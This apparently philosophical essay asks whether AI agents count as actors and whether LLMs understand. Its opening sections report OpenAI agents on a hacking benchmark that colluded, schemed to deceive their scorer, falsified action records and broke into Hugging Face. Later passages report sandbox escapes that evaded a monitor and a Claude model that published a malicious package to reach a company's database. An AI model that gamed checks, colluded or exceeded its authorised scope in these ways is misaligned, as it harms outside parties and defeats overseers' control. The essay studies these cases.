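### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these began to look for ways to cheat. While doing so, they found a place to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

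The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning (chains of thought). This was too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

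One such analysis classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment; each agent could have several. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer (the software that would mark their work) or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

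The agents also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it." At least one refused to take part. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

### What goal language explained

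A plain log of the incident would list commands and messages in order, without the reasoning text. Would someone who had that log learn more by attributing goals and beliefs to the system?

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden string for any task. An observer who credited them with wanting a passing score would expect them to submit the string and finish. Instead, agents spent days on elaborate schemes to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of those schemes. The agents had mistakenly concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a string that the agent had not obtained through the specified flaw. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they already had.

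False beliefs are a good test of the intentional stance. When a system's information is correct, we can often predict its behavior from the facts alone. Here the facts would have led us to expect the agents to submit their strings. The goal and the false belief together explain why they kept working, why they cared about information on the scorer, and why some tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They also help us predict what would have happened in a different case, which we couldn't learn from a log of events. If someone had convinced the agents on the first evening that no check existed, most would probably have submitted, and the attack might never have begun.

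Kenton and colleagues' test requires this kind of change, but nobody could run the experiment because METR had no access to the main model involved. The transcripts contain weaker evidence of the same sort. One agent had prepared a trick that would have sent the others information about the scorer, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk above 20% of failing its own task. Another agent, which coordinated much of the work on deceiving the scorer, had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

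Goal language was less useful in other respects. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Assuming that agents on the board do what the other agents are doing would have predicted that figure about as well as any list of individual motives.

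Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest, which doesn't fit an agent that wants only a high score for itself. We can explain this by adding a goal of helping the group, and many agents did write about helping their "peers". But if we add a new goal whenever the old ones fail, our explanations will fit any behaviour and so won't help us predict what an agent will do. The added goal is worth including here because it also explains other behaviour, such as agents passing on their notes when their own runs were ending.

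The chains of thought also call for caution, because they are text the model generated and may not reflect what actually produced its behaviour. But the agents' actions are also evidence of the false belief, since they spent days working on a problem that existed only if the belief was true. The word "belief" is useful here, but that doesn't settle whether an LLM literally has beliefs.

It is also unclear whether the actor was each agent or the group. The agents divided up work, assigned owners to projects, and developed conventions for holds and vetoes. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. By List and Pettit's standard, it was at best a poorly organised group agent. One member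 gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. During the period METR studied, the group never achieved its main aim of fooling the scorer. Its power came largely from the number of agents, so a capability test on a single agent would miss much of it.

### The view that these are tools or social technologies

Many social scientists think it is a mistake to look for agents in these systems. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses the knowledge and wishes of millions of people into one number that others can act on. On this account, a large model does something similar with text and pictures. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote,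 and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are not agents and that making them larger will not turn them into agents. In their view, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and form new goals, whereas large models only sample from a statistical summary of what people have produced and have no conception of truth and falsity. They think we are tempted to see large models as agents because people find large social systems hard to think about and so picture them as characters, as they already do with markets and states. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

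Farrell and colleagues argue that seeing the models as cultural technologies should raise our estimate of their potential impact, since print and markets helped transform whole societies. They dispute that the models are actors, but the second premise of that argument has weakened since March 2025. It describes a base model or a simple chatbot quite well. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on outside systems, proposed explanations for unexpected crashes, dropped one when other agents reported counterexamples, and set themselves projects that nobody had assigned. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might have such abilities, but thought that existing ones were very far from having them.

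The comparison with markets and bureaucracies also doesn't show that a large model can't be an agent. A corporation is a social technology, made of rules and records that coordinate the knowledge of many people, and it is also a standard example of a group agent. So a large model could be a new way of organising human culture and still, once connected to tools and given a task, pursue something in a way that others have to plan around. Farrell and colleagues' point about origins still holds. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, for example, came from reading a paper that people had written.

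A second group of sceptics focuses mainly on power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to treating AI like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, a model might discover a drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years.

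Kapoor and colleagues could accept everything METR reported about the agents' goals and still make this argument. It implies that a system's power depends heavily on the institutions around it, which fits the definition of power given above. But the argument applies much better to benefits that need cooperation than to harms that don't. A new drug has to pass through hospitals and regulators. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed nobody's approval, and they had spread through the company's infrastructure within three days of a few agents starting to look for a way in. Kapoor and colleagues partly recognise this, since they call for a more resilient society and describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

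*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by regulating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, when some advanced systems are no longer only instruments. The analogies do fail for a system that can look for gaps in its own restrictions. But that doesn't mean we need to treat such a system as an actor in every sense, because "treating a system as a powerful actor" covers several attitudes that require different things of the system.

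### Four things that "treating as an actor" can mean

The least demanding attitude is to guard against a system. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommended this in October 2026. According to The Next Web, he thinks companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an outsider's control, and should make sure an authorised person can stop it mid-task. A company restricts and monitors its senior staff without first working out what they are really like. It can do the same with a model, knowing only what the model could do with the access it has.

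Guarding against a system works better if we also use its goals to predict what it will do. Its behavior must fit the pattern that the intentional stance describes, but we don't have to decide whether it has a mind. Such predictions would have helped at OpenAI in July. Someone who expected agents with impossible tasks to keep looking for a passing score would have watched those agents most closely, and might have told them that their tasks could be faulty and that it was acceptable to stop.

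Holding a system responsible means blaming or praising it, or making it answer for what it did. California's response to the intrusion shows how much this can differ from predicting a system's behaviour. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a company culture that he said put growth ahead of safety. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had likewise subpoenaed the company in August.

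Yet the complaint describes the models in mental terms. A passage quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) accuses OpenAI of developing models that cheat and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This description is consistent with holding OpenAI responsible. A man who knows that his dog bites can be liable for a bite he never ordered, and the dog's temperament is part of the case against him. Similarly, the more predictable the models' pursuit of a passing score was, the stronger the argument that OpenAI should have prepared for it. OpenAI's statement that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed" may be true, but it doesn't rebut that argument.

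California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take away profits from the conduct it alleges. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation and says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of this. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

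These remedies would make little sense against the agents. A penalty can change what a company does because the company has money to lose and will still exist next year, whereas most of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI can retrain the weights that produced them, but engineers also modify faulty products, and people don't usually call that punishment. Praise comes more easily than punishment. A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it and others like it. A developer might well want future models to read about that refusal, whether or not the agent deserved credit.

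The most demanding attitude is to grant a system moral standing, which means that what happens to it matters for the system's own sake. Most philosophers connect moral standing with the capacity to suffer or to have interests, and neither power nor planning establishes that capacity. Moral standing and responsibility also do not always occur together. A newborn has moral standing but no responsibilities, and a corporation has legal responsibilities but is not thought to feel pain.

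In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reports. His warning is about the consequences of granting a status, so it can't show that no AI system deserves one. But the concern is realistic, because the law already has artificial persons that take on liability in place of human beings. The California suit, for example, names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, and so far no individual.

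## What is meant by saying that an AI system does or does not understand

Someone could have predicted much of what the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did without deciding whether they understood anything. But one side of the first dispute holds that a system without understanding is not an actor, and we can't assess that claim until we know what understanding requires. Philosophers have given at least four answers. A person who understands something in one of these senses usually understands it in the others too, so in everyday speech we have rarely had to choose between them.

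### Four accounts of understanding

On one account, to understand something is to be able to do the things that depend on understanding it. Someone who understands supply and demand can explain why rents rose, predict the effect of a rent cap, and handle a case the textbook doesn't cover. The evidence for this kind of understanding is success across a wide range of tasks, including new ones.

A second account looks at what produces the answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they look for three tiers of it inside LLMs:

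- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that peaked only for that bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
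- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. In its more demanding form, the system also keeps track of a situation as it changes.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a procedure that generates them, as when a small network stops relying on memorised sums and starts to calculate.

Evidence for these tiers has to come from inside the network. The bridge experiment is useful because it shows that the pattern helps cause the output rather than just accompanying it.

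On the third account, understanding also requires the right history. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because nothing connects it to him. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that LLM text has a similar defect, since the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. If they are right, two systems could produce the same sentences and only one of them would understand them. Telling which one would require looking at the record of how each system came about.

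People who accept this account still disagree about which history counts. If understanding requires contact with the world through senses or conversation, a model trained only on text does not understand. But some philosophers hold that an internal state represents a thing if a selection process kept that state because of its link to the thing. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that training is such a process, so LLMs meet this condition.

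The fourth account identifies understanding with a conscious grasp, such as the experience of suddenly seeing why a proof works. Evidence for this kind of understanding is the hardest to find, because we usually rely on what people report, and an LLM trained on human descriptions of experience could produce similar reports whether or not it had experiences. Even in people, feeling that one understands something is an unreliable guide to ability. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Many lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked.

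Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how far the four accounts can diverge. The work is strong evidence of ability in at least one part of number theory. Nobody has traced the computation, so we don't know whether the internal structure was of the right kind. Contact with the world is an odd requirement for understanding prime numbers, because nobody can see or touch them. We also have no agreed way to tell whether Claude experienced anything. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether Claude understood the proof, if they hold different accounts of understanding.

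### Three thought experiments

Ned Block argued against the ability account in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that matches what the two parties have typed so far, and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, understanding must depend partly on how a system arrives at its answers.

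The main reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each next word, a 500-word conversation would have 10⁵⁰⁰ versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block could accept this, because his claim was about what understanding is, and an imaginary machine is enough for that. But the reply matters for real systems, because no network that fits in a data centre can store an answer to everything. LLMs do recite some of their training text word for word, but if one keeps succeeding on questions that are really new, something inside it must be doing more than looking things up.

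In the Chinese Room thought experiment, from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a rule book in English. People push questions in Chinese under the door. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules, copies out the shapes the rules specify and pushes them back. The people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The rule book could contain any program, including one with all three of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, so the argument counts against the structural account as much as the ability account.

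Critics usually answer that Searle is only a component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He argued that he would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics respond that his brain would then be running two systems, and that when he says in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, he is reporting only on the English-speaking one.

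The picture of a man with a rule book also makes it easy to overlook the size of the program. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 30,000 years to produce a single token from an LLM with a trillion weights, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about a process like that. The only evidence that the room lacks understanding is how things seem to the man inside, so the argument will mostly persuade people who already think of understanding as a conscious grasp.

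In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller address LLMs directly with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages well enough to cut the cable and take one speaker's place. Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the remaining speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of words alone, since meaning connects words to something outside language. They reject the idea that fluency, or any structure learned purely from text, amounts to understanding, because they think understanding also requires the right kind of history.

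The octopus story's prediction about behaviour has not held up. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and got useless answers, but current LLMs answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller can still say that an LLM is passing on advice from people who have met bears. A deeper reply to them is that text carries a lot of information about the world. People write about things as they are, so the relations among words partly mirror the relations among things, and a network may recover that structure to predict the words. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the same structure could fit more than one subject, just as chess has the same structure whether it is played with bottle caps or carved pieces.

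The objection is weaker for many systems in use today. The octopus can't see the islands or move anything on them, but developers train these systems on pictures as well as text, and an agent that runs a command gets back the result.

### The robustness argument

Most evidence against understanding in LLMs comes from tests, not from thought experiments. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare the reasoning to that of a tutor whose pupil gets high marks in arithmetic, but does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor will start to wonder whether the pupil cheated or memorised the answers. They set out the argument in three steps:

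1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed reliably on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at some of these tasks.
3. We should therefore lower our confidence that it has the capacity, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

A well-known example concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In one classic test, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what she thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman changed such stories in 2023. In his version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original tests but often failed the altered ones, answering as if the character would still believe the label.

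Tests of later models haven't settled the question. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, beat most other models on most tests of this kind. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports mixed results. On HiToM, a test involving beliefs about other people's beliefs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.75 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.61. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.55, lower than its non-reasoning counterpart V3, which scored 0.69. R1's errors were concentrated in its longer answers.

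### Potemkin understanding

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams, which cover only a tiny part of a subject, work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will expose the mistake. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone set, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have. If LLMs misunderstand things in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the subject. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

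The researchers used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. (The published figure is 0.55, because the paper doubles the error rate so that 1 means chance.) They also failed 40% of the time both when asked to produce an example under given constraints and when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then said the lines didn't rhyme when asked about them.

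In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Its grades were wrong or inconsistent in about a third of cases. Together, these results don't clearly show that reasoning models understand concepts better.

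These are substantial failure rates, though the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers gave examples of errors they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but didn't test a comparison group of people. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. Adding correctly answered examples to the keystone set should have screened out models that could merely recite definitions, but it improved later results only modestly.

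Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten later or comparable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something to a specification and then judged whether the result met it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked for a single valid example and 0.60 when asked for a list. GPT-4o, which had contradicted itself so often in 2025, now agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests. It was an old model by then, so the difference probably comes from the tests, and we can't tell from the two studies whether LLMs have improved.

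Their medical results give a reason not to treat consistency as understanding. Among models with similar scores on medical exam questions, the more self-consistent ones reproduced more of the mistakes in a set that doctors had confirmed. The association holds between models, and the study can't show what causes it. It could arise because a model that approves whatever it has written will look very consistent and never catch its own errors.

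### Competence, performance and human mistakes

The usual reply to the robustness argument uses Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is underlying knowledge, and performance, which is what someone does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired mathematician who makes a mistake adding up a restaurant bill still understands addition. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues point out that LLMs have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because the tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then never receives the individual letters, so its mistake is more like failing to see them clearly than being unable to count.

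People also make predictable mistakes about things they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Early or small LLMs often made the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues see something similar in the riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. In the original, the boy's father has died in a car crash, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some LLMs gave that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died, because the question was so close to the familiar one that it brought out the familiar answer.

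A defender could abuse this reply by explaining away any failure as a slip in performance. The explanation is useful only if it predicts when the failure will disappear. Someone who falls for the Moses question will correct the answer as soon as we ask who built the Ark, and a model that fails on "strawberry" because of its tokens should do better if we put spaces between the letters. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Ullman's altered stories. When Pi and colleagues spelled out what the changes implied, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag, many of the errors went away. This suggests that the models could often represent the character's belief but had failed to work out what she could see.

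GPT-4o's bad rhymes fit this pattern too. It can define the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own lines break it, so it seems to know the scheme but have trouble writing to it. The classification errors are harder to explain this way, because the model only had to judge an example that someone else had written.

How much a failure matters also depends on the account of understanding. If understanding is an ability, a model that can define a concept but can't reliably use it understands it less well, whatever the cause. On the structural account, the failure is only evidence about what is inside the model. Failure doesn't bear directly on whether a model is conscious, since conscious people often fail tests.

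### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which player holds which squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on only such lists. They never gave it the rules or a depiction of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves almost every time. It did so even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training data. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

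To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this isn't conclusive, because the activity might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. So Li and colleagues changed the activity to what it would have been if a certain disc had the other colour. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one.

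Those probes had to be fairly complex, so the probes themselves, rather than the model, might have been working out the state of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes worked if they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". As Beckmann and Queloz put it, the model represented the board in a form that people could read, from the point of view of the player about to move.

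However, Beckmann and Queloz cite a later analysis by Lin and colleagues (2024), which found that the network relies on many local rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons act as a clock and favour edge squares late in the game. Nanda and colleagues also saw signs that the network relied less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, when shortcuts might work as well.

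The network represents the board even though it updates that representation with many local rules, and the interventions showed that it uses the representation. But the rules could fail in unusual positions where a general method would not. The network understands Othello well judging by its ability to make legal moves, and fairly well judging by its structure. If understanding requires contact with a real board, the network doesn't understand the game at all, and if it requires consciousness, hardly anyone would suggest that the network qualifies.

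### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to find out what a network has learned by watching how it learns something new. A person who understands how planets move can use that understanding on a new problem after seeing very few examples. So they gave networks small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the true state of the system, such as the position on an Othello board. For tasks with yes-or-no answers they measured two things:

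R-IB = P(same answer for x and x′, given that x and x′ are in the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer for x and x′, given that x and x′ are in different states)

A network that extrapolates from the state should score high on both R-IB and D-IB. One that gives the same answer to every input gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

Othello networks did poorly. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the state of the board. This result is compatible with the earlier experiments, because a network can contain a representation of the board and use it to pick moves without relying on it when it learns a different task.

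For planets, the researchers simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the planets' positions. It did this very accurately, even for solar systems it hadn't encountered. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet at each point. By Newton's law that force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that would fit them, they got nonsensical laws that bore no resemblance to Newton's and that differed from one set of solar systems to another.

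They compare the network to Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits from their geometry but could not explain them as Isaac Newton later did. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the network lacked principled understanding. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of data, and treats the reason as an open question. Part of the reason may be that the task didn't require knowledge of forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict its orbit.

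The experiment shows that a system can predict extremely well without having learned the underlying principle. It is much weaker evidence about systems like Claude, which were trained on physics textbooks and can write down Newton's law when asked. For them, the question is whether they apply the law to problems that require it.

Whether an LLM understands may vary from one problem to the next, because it usually has several mechanisms working on the same task at once. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and more principled procedures. They cite studies that found a circuit in LLMs that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but can be outweighed by other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content. As a result, the models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises about apples than one of the same form with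 sensible premises. A long record of correct answers to sensible arguments wouldn't reveal this, since both kinds of mechanism give the same answer there.

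## The argument that capability alone is enough

People who have to decide how to treat LLMs can't always wait for philosophers to agree on whether the systems understand anything. According to the capability argument, they don't need to:

1. A system's effects on the world depend on what it does.
2. What it does depends on its capabilities, its propensities and its opportunities.
3. We can establish all of these without settling whether it understands anything.
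4. So once a system's capabilities pass a high enough threshold, we should treat it as a powerful actor, whatever the truth about its understanding.

The argument's problems come largely from its conclusion mentioning only capabilities, when the second premise also lists propensities and opportunities.

### From submarines to existential risk

The most quoted version of this idea is from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1984 that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but a navy can learn all it needs to about a submarine's speed, range and weapons without deciding whether to use the word.

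The remark is persuasive when people agree on the facts and disagree about a word, but some disagreements about understanding are about facts. If understanding requires a certain kind of internal structure, then whether Claude has that structure is a fact about its weights, and someone could be wrong about it.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The paper proposes a scale for progress towards AGI, and one of its principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes. A system can therefore reach the top of the scale without humanlike understanding or consciousness. Morris and colleagues add that scientists have no agreed method of measuring consciousness. But the paper doesn't define what counts as an actor. It has a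 separate scale for autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people can choose to give a very capable system little autonomy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, argue that we can judge how dangerous an AI is from what it can do, whether or not it understands. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. ChatGPT does well on many tasks that weren't in its training, so in their view the question of whether it "really understands" starts to look like a quibble over definitions. They compare understanding to parts of an arm. A human arm needs blood and a robot arm doesn't, but any useful arm needs joints. Understanding might be like blood, which a capable system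 could do without, or like a joint, which a capable system must already have.

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen makes a narrower argument, which treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions. He imagines a method that makes an AI system conscious and changes nothing else. If the system was as intelligent as a cockroach before, it would still be as intelligent as a cockroach, and no more of a threat to humanity. He also quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose you have analysed a program and found that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change your prediction.

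VanRullen's argument applies to understanding only if understanding is a conscious grasp. He leaves open whether understanding requires anything else that LLMs lack. He also allows that consciousness could affect the risk indirectly in two ways. A conscious AI might feel empathy, which would make it less inclined to harm people, although he notes that conscious human beings have caused most existential threats so far. Or some advanced capabilities might be impossible without consciousness, in which case companies racing for those capabilities would end up building conscious systems. In both cases consciousness matters because it changes what a system can do or tends to do, so both are compatible with the capability argument.

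### Does understanding change the effects?

We can write the first premise as a claim about probabilities:

P(effects | behaviour, understanding) = P(effects | behaviour).

If we know everything a system will do, learning whether it understands what it does does not improve our forecast of the effects. Russell's program is an example, because he stipulates that we know what it will do.

People do react to what they believe about a system's mind. Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, describes the attention given to Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. News outlets ran headlines asking whether AI had become conscious. A *Wired* journalist who posed as an agent reported that the most successful post was about an agent's anxiety over mortality. VanRullen mentions the more serious risk that users might hurt themselves or others for the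 sake of an AI's supposed interests. But these effects come from people's beliefs and would be the same if the beliefs were false, so they don't refute the first premise.

### Capability without propensity

The second premise also has a simple mathematical form. For a particular kind of harm,

P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given opportunity) × P(success, given attempt).

Capability determines only the last factor, whether an attempt succeeds. Figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, let us separate this from the factor before it, whether the model makes an attempt. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, explains that testers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. In the weakest sandbox,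 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. An equally skilled model would have reached 45% if it never refused and zero if it always did.

A critic can therefore object that a system with capability but no propensity is a dangerous instrument, not an actor. A loaded gun can kill, but it doesn't select a target. We also can't learn from a test of skill alone what a system will choose to do.

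In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. An outside company had built the exercises, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available.

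The mistake created the opportunity. Anthropic already knew a good deal about the capability, since it ran such exercises to measure hacking skill, and it released its models with safeguards that block this kind of work. It had also seen milder forms of the behaviour, but it found no sign of anything this severe in its checks before release.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 read that a simulated employee would periodically install a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It set out to register the name and upload a malicious package. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, and briefly looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It published the package after well over a thousand actions, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials,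 which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Throughout, Mythos 5 mostly wrote that it was in a simulation. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

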